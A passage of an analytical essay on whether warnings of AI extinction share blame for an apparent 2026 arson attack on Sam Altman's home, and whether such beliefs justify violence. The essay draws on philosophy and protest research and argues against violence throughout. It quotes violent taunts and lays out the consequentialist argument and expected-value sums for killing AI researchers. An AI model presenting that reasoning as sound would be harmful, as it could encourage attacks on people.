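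Lawful outlets also have to offer some chance of success. Wright thinks the critics overlook how hard powerful people have made it to regulate AI. He mentions the $50 million that Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave to Leading the Future, and says the network backed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. If Moreno-Gama believed that money had closed off ordinary politics, Wright sees no reason to count this as a lesser cause than Yudkowsky's arguments. The published evidence about Moreno-Gama does provide a reason, because it concerns extinction and contains little about lobbying. Still, Wright's general account of why people give up on lawful methods is at least as plausible as the critics'.

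### Do the people who gave the warning share the blame?

Some critics call warnings of extinction "stochastic terrorism". They mean that public speech can make an attack likely without calling for one. The attack is "stochastic", or random, because the speaker can't predict who will carry it out or when.

Any alarming message that reaches a hundred million people will reach some who are violent or very ill, whether it concerns AI, climate change, abortion or the conduct of health insurers. Accusing a speaker therefore requires more than showing that a warning made violence more likely. It requires something such as evidence that the speaker painted particular people as enemies and carried on after learning that listeners were taking it as encouragement. American law sets a much higher bar for punishment. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, the government may not punish a speaker for advocating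 violence unless the words are meant to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so.

In his April 2026 essay, Yudkowsky responds to the charge by accepting that leaders have a duty to ask their followers to stay peaceful, and says that they already do so. But some people in any population are mentally ill, so he thinks no movement can promise that its appeals will always succeed. He argues that if one unstable listener were enough reason to stop discussing a subject, the least reasonable person in the country would decide what everyone else may discuss. He adds that silence does more harm as the technology becomes more dangerous, and gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that has found serious security flaws in every major operating system. One could also make the same charge against critics who tell frightened people that a true believer would be attacking AI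 companies, since a listener might act on what they say.

Wright holds that speakers are not morally responsible when listeners do things the speakers neither support nor meant to encourage, and that making speakers legally liable would threaten liberal democracy. He still thinks it is healthy to ask which kinds of speech make attacks more likely, so that conscientious people can choose their words better. His view of moral responsibility seems right for speakers who take reasonable care, but it is too generous to someone who writes about putting bullets through developers' heads, because a listener could reasonably take that as approval of violence.

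Blaming everyone who spoke of extinction would also mean blaming the heads of the AI companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* collects examples:

- **2014:** Elon Musk says of AI, "We are summoning the demon".
- **2015:** Altman calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".
- **2023:** Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sign the one-sentence statement on extinction.
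- **2025:** Altman compares the work to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
- **January 2026:** Amodei writes, "Humanity needs to wake up".

After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", though he wrote in the same post that fear of AI was justified. Wright reports that he also called a critical New Yorker profile of him "incendiary" and wondered about the power of words. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found the appeal for calm hollow. Altman had spent a decade warning about AI, and his company had lobbied against a California bill on AI safety. Gizmodo describes the executives' warnings as partly a sales tactic. That can't fully explain the warnings, since Altman published his 2015 warning months before he helped found OpenAI, when he had no AI model to sell.

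If warning of extinction makes a person responsible for the attack, Altman shares responsibility for the firebombing of his own home. Hardly anyone believes that, which suggests that the rule is wrong. The critics could answer that executives describe a danger they hope to manage, while some campaigners describe the executives as murderers. That difference is real, but the fault then lies in how people speak of their opponents, not in the warning itself. The executives may also have made the warning more credible than any campaigner could, because people expect activists to exaggerate but don't expect a company to say that its own product might end the human race.

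### How should people speak if the warning is true?

Someone who thinks the danger is real has a strong reason to keep talking about it. With about eight billion people alive, public warnings would save 8,000 lives on average if they lowered the chance of extinction by just one in a million. That could outweigh a good deal of harm from rare attacks. This argument assumes that warnings do lower the risk, which many critics deny, and Weiss-Blatt calls the whole discourse misleading. The argument also covers only whether to warn people at all, and a particular phrase is worth the risk of encouraging violence only if the public would understand the danger less well without it.

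Many of the phrases that critics quote fail this test. Stop AI accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone", and Reichstadter said of its staff, "These people want to see you dead". There is no evidence that anybody at OpenAI wants that. A campaigner could drop both lines and still say that the company may be about to cause a catastrophe, that nobody knows how to prevent it and that governments should step in. Listeners would learn just as much about the danger, with less talk of villains. Some accusation would remain however the warning was worded, because anyone who says that a product may kill everyone is also saying that its makers are endangering everyone.

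Abrams wants executives to be open about risks while avoiding "doomerism", and she quotes Amodei's advice from early 2026 to discuss them in a "sober, fact-based" way. Around the same time, Amodei told humanity to wake up. Sober language is easier for someone who thinks the risk is small or unclear than for someone like Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die and would mislead his readers if he sounded less worried than he is. He could still explain how sure he is and why, and say which experts disagree, without pretending to be calm.

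Nobody seems to have tested whether leaving out accusations against named individuals would make warnings less likely to lead to violence. An experiment could randomly assign people to read the same warning with or without such accusations, then measure how well they understood the danger and how they felt about violence. This would show which version makes ordinary readers more hostile, but probably not which one leads someone to attack, because attackers are so rare that a sample of several thousand people would be unlikely to include one.

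## Does believing in a high risk of extinction commit a person to violence?

For years, people who warn that AI could kill everyone have heard the taunt that if they really believed it, they would be attacking AI companies. One X user asked Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, "why don't you go bomb a data center?" Another wrote of people who fear extinction but refuse to use violence, "they are weak, they believe in nothing". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks extinction is likely, quoted these and several similar posts in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* after the attack on Altman's home.

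### The argument behind the taunt

*Taking political violence seriously*, a LessWrong essay whose author opposes violence, describes a friend who reasoned roughly like this:

1. If nobody stops it, AI development will probably kill everyone.
2. People should do everything they can to prevent something so terrible.
3. Violence against the people who build AI would help to prevent it, because it would frighten them and alarm the public.
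4. So people who accept the first premise should use violence.

Critics use this argument in two ways. Some point out that believers stay peaceful and conclude that they don't mean what they say. Others take for granted that violence would be monstrous and conclude that the first premise is false or that nobody should be allowed to say it. Zvi regards this as a trap, since critics can treat a believer who endorses violence as a menace and ignore one who rejects it.

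In the LessWrong thread *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, the original poster called violence "the logical conclusion of their worldview", but meant the word to include disruption such as cyberattacks. One participant replied that they had only heard people attribute this argument to others, never make it sincerely. If Moreno-Gama wrote the document that police say they found on him, it would be an exception.

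### Are peaceful believers insincere?

People who make the charge of insincerity overlook the second and third premises. A person can be certain that AI will kill everyone and still think murder is wrong or useless. Someone in the LessWrong thread made this point by asking the same question about ethical vegans. Many of them believe farms torture animals by the billion, yet hardly any attack farmers, and few people conclude that vegans secretly approve of factory farming.

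A fairer test of sincerity is whether believers act on their belief in ways that wrong no one. One post that Zvi quotes jokes that people who call attacks on researchers ineffective would rather pay AI companies $200 a month. This is a better criticism than the one about bombs, because anyone can cancel a subscription without wronging others. By this test, Reichstadter's thirty-day hunger strike and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic are good evidence that both men meant what they said.

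Some people who fear extinction make a milder version of the charge against their own side. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AI industry* argues that campaigners who won't call developers evil look like hypocrites who don't believe in the danger. It asks for condemnation, not violence. But someone can think a company endangers everyone without thinking its engineers are evil, since they may simply be mistaken. Zvi wants campaigners to stop using "evil" and "murderers" even when they consider the words accurate.

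### Can the belief be false because its consequences are unacceptable?

*Taking political violence seriously* describes a friend who felt that if superintelligence were possible, he would want to kill everyone working on it. He therefore concluded that superintelligence must be impossible. The essay's author sensed that he was afraid.

In his April 2026 essay, Yudkowsky says that rejecting a claim because somebody could use it to argue for violence is an appeal to consequences, which means judging whether a claim is true by whether its results would be welcome. He jokes that for this reasoning to work, the laws of physics would have to rule out every event that could be used to argue for violence. Suppose an engineer reports that a chemical tank is about to explode. The report might lead an angry neighbour to attack the factory's manager, but the risk of an attack doesn't make the tank any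 safer.

The argument can look like a proof by contradiction. Most people are sure that its conclusion, that people should murder AI researchers, is false. If they are right, at least one premise must also be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which one. The first premise is a prediction about machines, the second is a moral principle that allows people to do anything to prevent a disaster, and the third is a prediction about what violence would achieve. Anyone who finds the conclusion monstrous has an obvious reason to doubt the second premise. Someone who keeps that principle and rejects the first premise instead is using their feelings about murder to predict how a computer will behave.

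One version of this reasoning is sound. A person whose argument ends in murder should recheck every step, including the estimate of extinction risk, because people who reached such conclusions in the past were usually wrong somewhere. The mistake may be in any of the premises.

### Killing puppies to cure cancer

Yudkowsky answers the taunt mainly by disputing the third premise. He imagines the parent of a child who may have terminal cancer, and asks how sure the parent must be of the diagnosis before starting to kill puppies. He says it doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, and an act isn't useful merely because it is terrible. He thinks violence against AI developers is equally useless, since other people and companies would carry on the work.

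If *p* is the chance of extinction without an attack and *q* is the chance with one, whether the attack would help depends on the difference between *p* and *q*, not on the size of *p*. The table gives invented figures for three people, assuming a world population of eight billion.

| Person | Without an attack | With an attack | Expected deaths from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects doom, thinks an attack is useless | 95% | 95% | No change |
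| Expects doom, thinks an attack would backfire | 95% | 95.1% | 8 million more |
| Doubts doom, thinks an attack would help | 1% | 0.9% | 8 million fewer |

On these calculations alone, only someone who thinks AI will probably be harmless has a reason to attack. A high *p* only sets an upper limit on how much good any action could do. The taunt therefore applies equally to many of the people who make it, since a critic who admits a one percent chance of extinction and thinks violence would reduce it also ought to explain why he isn't violent.

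In one online discussion, a critic claimed that for somebody whose p(doom) is 100 percent, any action with some chance of success is worth trying. This is contradictory, because nothing can succeed if doom is certain. Another participant asked where a pessimist's remaining hope comes from. The second person in the table sees a five percent chance of survival. Suppose four of those percentage points depend on an international agreement and one on luck. An attack that briefly delayed development might add a tenth of a point. If it also made an agreement one twentieth less likely, it would subtract two tenths, and the chance of extinction would rise to 95.1 percent. Because most of this pessimist's small remaining hope depends on cooperation, he has more reason than most people to avoid anything that damages it.

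### Why uselessness is not enough

*Taking political violence seriously* calls the comparison with puppies a poor analogy, because it is much more reasonable to think that attacking a researcher would slow AI than to think that killing a puppy would cure a child. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested a closer comparison, in which a man on a crusade against cancer attacks nuclear power stations. He is wrong about how to prevent cancer, but one can see how he made the mistake.

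Yudkowsky also writes that shutting down five percent of AI research would leave everyone dead after slightly more time. That time might be useful if it allowed a treaty to be negotiated. Another reader pointed out that "violence doesn't help at all" differs from "violence helps less than peaceful action", and worried that the essay relies too heavily on the first claim.

At these stakes, the difference matters a great deal to someone who only adds up consequences. One life is an eight-billionth of the world's population, so such a person would approve of a murder that lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in eight billion, if it had no other effects and there was no better option. The objection that it almost certainly wouldn't work need not change their mind. Suppose they think a killing has a 99 percent chance of achieving nothing and a one percent chance of lowering the risk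 of extinction by one in a million. They would still expect it to save 80 lives on average, for one death.

One answer is that violence would do more harm than good, and considerable evidence supports this. But nobody can measure an attack's effect on human survival to within one part in eight billion. This answer also leaves out the victim. If the only objection to killing someone is that it would be bad strategy, there might be no objection when killing is good strategy.

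### Rules against killing

Most people who reject violence against AI developers do so on principle, rather than by calculating how many lives it would save. Zvi writes that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". Ordinary morality has many such rules. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to get organs for five dying ones. Altman has the same right to his life as that patient. Anyone who attacks him also decides alone, without giving him a chance to answer, that he is guilty of a catastrophe that hasn't happened and that he may sincerely expect to avoid.

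A second reason for the rule is that the other side could claim the same exception. Some accelerationists believe that AI will cure deadly diseases and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer. Zvi reports that people have made threats and called for violence for this reason. If a sincere belief that someone is causing mass death were enough to justify killing them, people on both sides could justify killing, and at least one side would be wrong. One respondent in the LessWrong thread also warns that people who openly advocate violence are telling their opponents that the same rules make the advocates legitimate targets.

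An absolute rule against killing is hardest to defend when killing one person really would save everyone. Following the rule would then mean letting all eight billion people die, which few people can accept. Many philosophers who believe in such rules allow an exception when enough lives are at stake, and someone who fears extinction may think that AI passed that point long ago. But the exception also requires that the killing be nearly certain to prevent the disaster and that no lesser action could. Nobody who attacks one person at one of several competing companies can know that either condition is met. Allowing the exception is still risky, because a mistaken person may believe that it applies to him.

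Resistance to tyranny is another hard case for an absolute rule against political violence. Zvi's article opens by condemning such violence with "No exceptions", and one of his readers objected that rebelling against a corrupt state takes violence. *Taking political violence seriously* adds that the law rests on force. Zvi does exempt the state's enforcement of the law, but that exemption doesn't cover the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944, and hardly anyone now condemns them.

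A narrower rule, that private violence is wrong wherever people can still publish, vote, sue and protest, is easier to defend. Opponents of AI in the United States can do all of these things. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked what should happen if the law refuses to act because technology companies have captured politics. The worry is fair, but people who lose political arguments very often believe that money or corruption beat them. If that belief were enough to justify killing, the rule would protect hardly anyone.

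### "Corrupted hardware"

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, gave a different reason for keeping such rules. He argued that people evolved to believe they are seizing power for the good of the tribe when they are benefiting themselves, and he called this running on "corrupted hardware". A harmful act can look generous and necessary to a person with this bias, who doesn't notice the bias. The feeling that a murder would serve the greater good is therefore weak evidence that it would.

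His remedy is the paradoxical-sounding rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He avoided the milder wording "even when it seems to be for the good of the tribe" because people would answer that in their case it really is.

Yudkowsky tested the rule on a well-known puzzle in which pushing one person in front of a train is the only way to save five others and is certain to work. He wrote that a human could reply that nobody with a human brain can ever be that certain. An artificial mind without the bias might be right to push, but the human would still refuse. He then admitted that this reply seemed like a dodge, because the real world is harsh enough to force such choices on people. He also admitted that his rule was still "just consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up", since the reason for refusing to weigh up murders is that weighing them up has terrible results.

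This argument is about grabbing power, but it can also apply to a person who attacks an AI company. Although an attacker can mostly expect prison, the desire to be a hero, to matter, or to punish someone they hate can distort a person's judgement in much the same way. The rule also doesn't depend on the evolutionary story. One participant in the LessWrong thread recommends it because people are "generally not smart enough" to predict what will follow when they break a basic moral rule.

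The size of the stakes causes more trouble for the rule against killing. Suppose a thousand people over the years become convinced that one killing would save the world, and one of them is right. If they all obey the rule, 999 pointless killings are avoided, but everyone dies. Someone who only counts lives would have to prefer the thousand killings. The rule can withstand this objection only if the mistaken killings also endanger the world, for example by wrecking the cooperation that a treaty needs, or if the one correct killer practically never exists. Both are plausible in the case of AI, but the argument then depends once again on violence failing.

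Escaping that dependence requires believing that killing an innocent person is wrong in itself. Zvi seems to believe this. Yudkowsky did not in 2008, when he wrote that he followed humanity's prohibitions without thinking them right apart from their results.

Philosophers have long discussed this problem without reference to AI. In *The abusability objection*, Chappell (2023) considers the worry that utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results, is dangerous because people make horrific mistakes in the name of the greater good. He looks for ways to guard against those mistakes, and questions whether it counts against a theory if the theory advises people not to accept it. A moral theory might be true and still be unsafe if people apply it badly.

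### The most mistaken person acts

Even if every member of a group reasons fairly well, the group can still do harm when any one of them can act alone. If a hundred people independently judge a harmful act, each with a 99 percent chance of judging it correctly, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With a thousand people, it is more than 99.9 percent. The person who goes ahead is the one who made the worst mistake, and the others' good judgement doesn't prevent the harm. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

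*Alistair's shortform*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to a blockade of OpenAI's offices. Most people worried about AI might expect a blockade to make their cause look crazy, while a few disagree and do it anyway. The suggested remedy is to talk to a larger group first and listen to their arguments. One participant thought the problem was less serious for protests against fossil fuel companies.

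A blockade is not violence, and the remedy works much better for it than for an attack. People planning a protest can ask hundreds of others what they think. Somebody planning an attack can't, because the planning is a crime and most of the people he asked would call the police. He can consult only people who already agree with him, and they are the least likely to notice his mistake.

The hard case is a lone dissenter who is right, since a rule that nobody may act without general agreement would have silenced many whistleblowers and the first people to warn about AI. The curse matters most when an act is harmful and nobody can undo it, so it doesn't require everyone to defer to the majority about everything. A person who publishes a foolish warning can withdraw it later. The same reasoning counts against the AI companies, because if several of them could build superintelligence, the one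 that most underestimates the danger is likely to build it first.

### Could an attacker claim self-defence?

If AI developers really are about to kill everyone, an attacker might say that he is only defending himself and others. Little or no published philosophy seems to apply the ethics of self-defence to AI developers, but the general theory is well developed. Its central question is when a person becomes liable to defensive harm, meaning that someone could harm them to stop a threat without wronging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* describes several answers. Some philosophers think that attackers forfeit their right not to be killed, while others think that the right never covered people while they were attacking someone. On a broader view, people are liable to a harm whenever they have a duty to bear it.

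Philosophers also disagree about how much a person must be at fault to be liable. Some say that being responsible for a wrongful threat is enough, even if the person acted in good faith. On this view, an engineer who carefully considered the risk and judged it tiny might be liable if that judgement was wrong. Others say the person must be blameworthy, a standard that would excuse the engineer but perhaps not an executive who believed the risk was high and carried on.

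An attack is unjustified on either view, because defensive force must also be necessary and proportionate. Almost any force would be proportionate if it saved all of humanity, but necessity is much harder to show. Killing is unnecessary if a less harmful method would stop the threat, or if the killing itself wouldn't stop it. Some philosophers treat necessity as part of what makes a person liable, and others treat it as a separate limit on the defender, but both groups forbid unnecessary killing.

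Yudkowsky and others argue that a dangerous system might hide what it can do, and that nobody knows how much further development can go before disaster. If they are right, an outsider can't know that a particular project is the fatal one, or that stopping it would save anybody. This also makes an attack harder to justify as self-defence, because the attacker knows much less than the victim in the standard example, who sees one person coming at him with a knife.

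### Should leaders stress that violence is wrong or that it fails?

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky spends far longer explaining why violence would fail than why it would be wrong, and other prominent members of the AI risk community have argued similarly. Some people find this sinister. Zvi quotes a post telling Yudkowsky that his only logical reason for rejecting smaller acts of violence is that they "aren't as effective". A LessWrong commenter recalled people asking whether this meant terrorism would be worth it if it were practical. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky replied that he had not said that, and linked to his 2008 essay.

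Zvi calls the complaint perhaps the worst argument of all. He says people stress that violence would fail because that part isn't obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that murder is wrong. He also objects that nobody can pass the test, since critics still blame a speaker who calls violence both immoral and ineffective for not adding that he would condemn it even if it worked. He compares this to asking a partner "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and being angry at having had to ask.

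He is right that an omission of this kind is poor evidence of a secret wish to kill, since people leave out what they assume everyone accepts. But the complaint is more reasonable as a criticism of Yudkowsky's arguments than of his character. Both his comparison with puppies and his 2008 rule depend on the results of violence, so a listener may fairly ask what he would say if the results were different.

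*Taking political violence seriously* criticises Zvi from the opposite direction. It also calls violence immoral, but says that absolute condemnation would not satisfy someone who believed violence could work, because such a person already accepts that killing is normally wrong and thinks that preventing extinction matters more. The essay therefore argues on that person's terms. It admits that there would be an argument for an imaginary act that killed a great many people but was certain to halt AI indefinitely. But it says that no such act is available, and that violence on a scale large enough to matter would be harder to organise than a global ban.

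The argument that violence would not work may reach someone whom a moral condemnation would not. Unlike condemnation, though, it could prompt a reader to look for a plan that would work. PauseAI put more weight on the moral reason when it condemned the attack on Altman's home. A speaker can give both reasons, but should probably put the moral one first. The public needs to hear that the speaker would not kill Altman even if it helped. Anyone tempted by violence who thinks he has found a way to make it succeed needs to hear this too, because only the moral reason still applies to him.

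## Would violence help or harm the effort to stop AI?

Yudkowsky argues that attacking the people in charge of AI companies wouldn't stop the work, because even they couldn't stop it by refusing to do it. Several companies compete to build the most capable systems, recruit from the same pool of researchers and raise money from investors who will back whichever of them is still working. In his April 2026 essay, he imagines Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, deciding that the work is too dangerous and trying to close his laboratory. Yudkowsky expects that Google would fire him and appoint someone else, and that if Google's founders ended its AI research altogether, the researchers would take jobs at other companies.

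### Replaceable people and partial halts

Yudkowsky says the same about discoveries. He thinks no single researcher is essential, and that if the one about to make the next advance died in an accident, someone else would make a different advance a few months later. Researchers sometimes use this to excuse staying in their jobs, and he thinks they are right about the facts, whether or not the facts excuse them. Stopping the work in one country would also not be enough, because a superintelligence built in another could kill people everywhere.

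In most campaigns, a partial victory is worth something. Stopping one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, and an opponent of abortion can count a ban in one state as a gain. Yudkowsky argues that AI is different because a smaller industry would still reach superintelligence, only later. The delay would also be shorter than the size of the cut suggests. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away and 5 percent of the world's AI researchers stop work for good. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the delay would be about six months. But large groups of researchers duplicate one another's work. If progress rose only with the square root of their number, the delay would be about three months, and it would shrink further as companies hired replacements.

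The argument can be overstated. Some teams are better than others, replacements take time to find, and three months could matter if governments were about to sign a treaty. The argument also counts against many peaceful measures, because a town that refuses a data centre or an engineer who resigns delays the industry very little. Yudkowsky accepts this and says keeping data centres out of a state may hold down its electricity prices but won't prevent extinction.

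Unlike setting fire to someone's house, passing a law can lead to broader measures. Yudkowsky describes being asked about a proposal to ban new data centres nationally until sensible regulations were in place. He replied that data centres abroad would be just as dangerous. The proposal's backers later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations, a change he thinks his advice may have influenced. A national law with such a rule can become the model for a treaty.

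One reader of the essay suggested that an attacker may hope to deter people from working on AI. The reader argued that people enter the field for money and prestige, and fewer would do so if it might get them killed. To work, this would have to frighten people in every company and country at once and keep them frightened, while wealthy companies could hire guards. In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* reported that some technology leaders had begun to travel with armed guards and others avoided talking about AI so as not to attract attention. Leaders who had been giving dire warnings about jobs now emphasized the benefits, while their companies kept developing more sophisticated models. If fear of attack contributed to this, it made executives quieter about the dangers without slowing the work.

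Another reader compared violence to a hunger strike, since both show that a person takes the danger seriously enough to sacrifice his own future. The document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama similarly says the writer had to show he was sincere. But a hunger striker shows the same commitment without harming anyone else. Much of the public also doubts the judgement of people who predict extinction, and an attack gives them more reason to.

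Yudkowsky's model for success is the effort to limit nuclear weapons. In 1945 many people feared that if every country had such weapons, somebody would eventually use them. They built a coalition, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on limiting the spread of the weapons despite hating each other. Attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they were serious would have left every country with the same reasons to arm. One reader objected that governments acted only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. If so, a ban on superintelligence may also have to wait for a disaster or a near miss caused by the technology. An attack on an executive would not have the same effect, because governments would learn nothing from it about how dangerous AI is.

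### The damage that opponents of violence expect

An attack could also make a treaty harder to get. The public might stop listening to people it associates with firebombs, as environmentalists have found. A few of them committed arson or drove metal spikes into trees to stop loggers, and the spikes injured people. Such activists came to be called "ecoterrorists", and the word still affects how people see a movement whose members are overwhelmingly peaceful.

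Governments might also use an attack to justify restricting protest and monitoring critics of AI, including those who condemned the attack. Officials could begin to treat AI as a national security issue, which would move decisions to agencies that work in secret. Outsiders would then learn less about what AI systems can do. A treaty would require sharing information with China, which would then look like helping an adversary.

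This last prediction needs qualifying, because many treaty supporters want governments to regard superintelligence as a national security threat. MIRI's draft treaty relies on intelligence agencies to detect violations. The harm would come if a government instead saw AI companies as assets to protect and their critics as the threat.

Yudkowsky thinks the public is right to penalise a cause that appears to gain from violence, even when its leaders condemn the violence. Otherwise leaders could send assassins and then disown them. But the penalty gives a movement's opponents a reason to provoke violence among its followers. He compares this to police who dislike a march, let looters join it and then prevent the marchers from stopping them.

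### What a taunt reveals about the person who makes it

Yudkowsky collects examples, from before and after the attack on Altman's home, of accelerationists telling people who fear extinction that they ought to be violent. He argues that accelerationists would be afraid to provoke violence if it really threatened AI development, and that they encourage it because they expect to gain from the public reaction and regard Altman as replaceable. He addresses this argument to young people who might be tempted by violence, and tells them to judge it by what their opponents evidently expect from it. He adds that many accelerationists don't behave this way, and that one objected in the replies to a taunt he quotes.

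Taunts from opponents are good evidence that violence would hurt the cause only if the people taunting have thought about strategy. Many people who post that a true believer would bomb something are probably just mocking what they see as hypocrisy. If they assume nobody will act on the taunt, they have no reason to ask who would benefit if someone did. They could also be wrong about their own interests. Even so, someone considering violence should be suspicious if most of the encouragement comes from people who want his cause to lose.

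### Campaigns since 1900

Yudkowsky also says that statistics favour nonviolent movements, especially in countries with working police forces. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), a book by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan that members of Stop AI liked to cite. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. They classified each by its main method and counted it as a success if it achieved its stated goal. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. The United States Institute of Peace similarly says that nonviolent campaigns for the hardest political goals succeed about half the time, even when governments respond with violence.

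Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference mainly by how many people take part. Far more people, including the old, the cautious and those with families, will join a march or a strike than an armed group. A large and varied movement also has more friends and relatives among the police, soldiers and officials whose cooperation the government needs.

Campaigns don't choose their methods at random, however. Some take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed, and these would have had poor prospects with either method. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for such differences, but they couldn't randomly assign campaigns to violence or nonviolence. Their cases are also mass campaigns, so the 26 percent doesn't apply to one man acting alone. His chances would presumably be worse, since he lacks the strength that let some armed movements win.

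### Experiments on public support

Experiments avoid the problem of choice because researchers decide whether the protesters are violent. Participants read a violent or nonviolent account of a real or invented protest, then say how much they support the protesters. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of many such studies. It counted marches, roadblocks and peaceful occupations as nonviolent, and acts intended to harm opponents or their property as violent.

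In the experiments, nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Violent protest had an estimated effect of −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, which is consistent with modest harm, no effect or a small benefit. The experiments therefore support the claim that peaceful protest wins more sympathy than violence, but they don't establish that violence makes a movement less popular than no protest would.

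This does little to support an attack, because the attacker could have protested peacefully. Orazani and colleagues also expected people to tolerate violence least when it happens in their own country and its target isn't the state. An attack on an American company meets both conditions for American readers. The advantage for nonviolence varied a good deal between experiments. It was 0.43 standard deviations in one and only 0.04 in another.

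Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* examined why people prefer peaceful movements, using an experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in autumn 2019. Nonviolent tactics strongly increased support, mainly because people thought them morally better and less because they thought them more effective. Campaigners who reject violence only because it fails therefore leave out the reason that matters most to the public.

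### Protest and voting in the 1960s

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) compared protests led by black Americans between 1960 and 1972 with newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress, opinion polls and votes by county. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963. Concern about crime and disorder reached about 41 percent in August 1967, after a summer of riots.

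Wasow found that nonviolent protest drew favourable coverage, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in nearby counties. When protesters started the violence, reporters and politicians talked more about restoring order and less about the protesters' demands.

Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of riots from other differences between places. Rain kept people indoors after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, so wetter places had fewer riots for reasons unrelated to politics. He compared how places voted that November and estimated that violent protest moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent. He thinks this may have decided the election for Richard Nixon, who had campaigned on law and order.

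The political scientist Ryan Enos, whom Blei quotes in an article on the research, warns against applying it directly to the present. Racial tension was then close to its peak for the century, and the riots destroyed far more than recent ones have. The case of AI differs even more, since one fire at a gate isn't a riot and fear of AI doesn't divide Americans neatly by party. Wasow's results for peaceful protest may not apply to AI either. Civil rights leaders chose Selma, Alabama, for their voting rights protests partly because television stations were nearby, and police beat the marchers. Police have mostly just arrested the people who block the doors of AI companies, which attracts much less sympathy.

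In a review on Commons Library, a website for campaigners, the research group Social Change Lab also concludes that nonviolent tactics are more likely to succeed. The review relies partly on Wasow, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of his results.

### Do extremists make moderates more popular?

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's radicals on support for its moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. The moderates gained support when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence, but not when the radicals only had radical demands. The radical tactics seem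 to have made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison.

This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that violence always backfires. If it applied to AI, an attack might make PauseAI look sensible and win it members. But participants in the experiments could see that the two groups were separate. After April 2026, critics such as Tan treated the attacker and the peaceful groups as one movement, and a group can't benefit from a contrast that the public doesn't notice. People may also like a moderate group more without becoming readier to accept its policy. The researchers measured reactions within minutes, before any arrests, trials or new laws.

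A movement can also get the benefits of a radical flank without violence. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25 motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same members of the public before and after. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is a correlation, but it comes from a real protest. In experiments by Eric Shuman and colleagues (2021), nonviolent protest that broke social rules worked best on people who had been resisting change. It put pressure on them while the protesters still appeared to have constructive intentions.

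In experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published in 2020, extreme tactics such as blocking traffic reduced support for the movement that used them. A blockade may therefore make the group that stages it unpopular while helping a moderate group in the same movement. Whether a disruptive group such as Stop AI helps or harms the cause probably depends on whether the public can tell it apart from the movement's other groups.

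### Which objections survive?

Critics of this research say it covers the wrong kind of campaign, because Chenoweth and Stephan studied attempts to overthrow governments or win independence, whereas the AI risk community wants governments to adopt a policy. This difference means that the 53 percent figure doesn't measure the chance of getting an AI treaty, but it doesn't help the case for violence. An armed movement can win independence by making a territory too difficult to hold, or overthrow a government and take its place. But a treaty on superintelligence needs the willing cooperation of the United States and China, and no armed group could take power in both.

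The same reasoning applies to most of the violent movements that won. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay mentioned the American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks, who both took power, and Orazani and colleagues add that the Irish Republican Army arguably advanced Irish independence. Violence does sometimes work, but all of these movements wanted control of one country. One reader also pointed out that several former members of the Weather Underground, which bombed American buildings in the 1970s, later held university posts. But the group wanted a revolution and didn't get one, so its members' later careers don't show that it succeeded.

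Violence aimed at changing policy is harder to judge. Wasow cites a 1997 study by Richard Fording, who found that under certain conditions, political violence by black Americans led to more welfare spending. He also cites a 2019 study by Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, who found that a riot in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and moved opinion on local education measures in a liberal direction. These findings contradict the claim that riots always push policy the wrong way. But a city can spend more on its own schools or poor families without anyone else's agreement, and each extra dollar does some good. By contrast, a government that halted AI development alone would gain very little safety if Yudkowsky is right that partial halts don't protect anyone.

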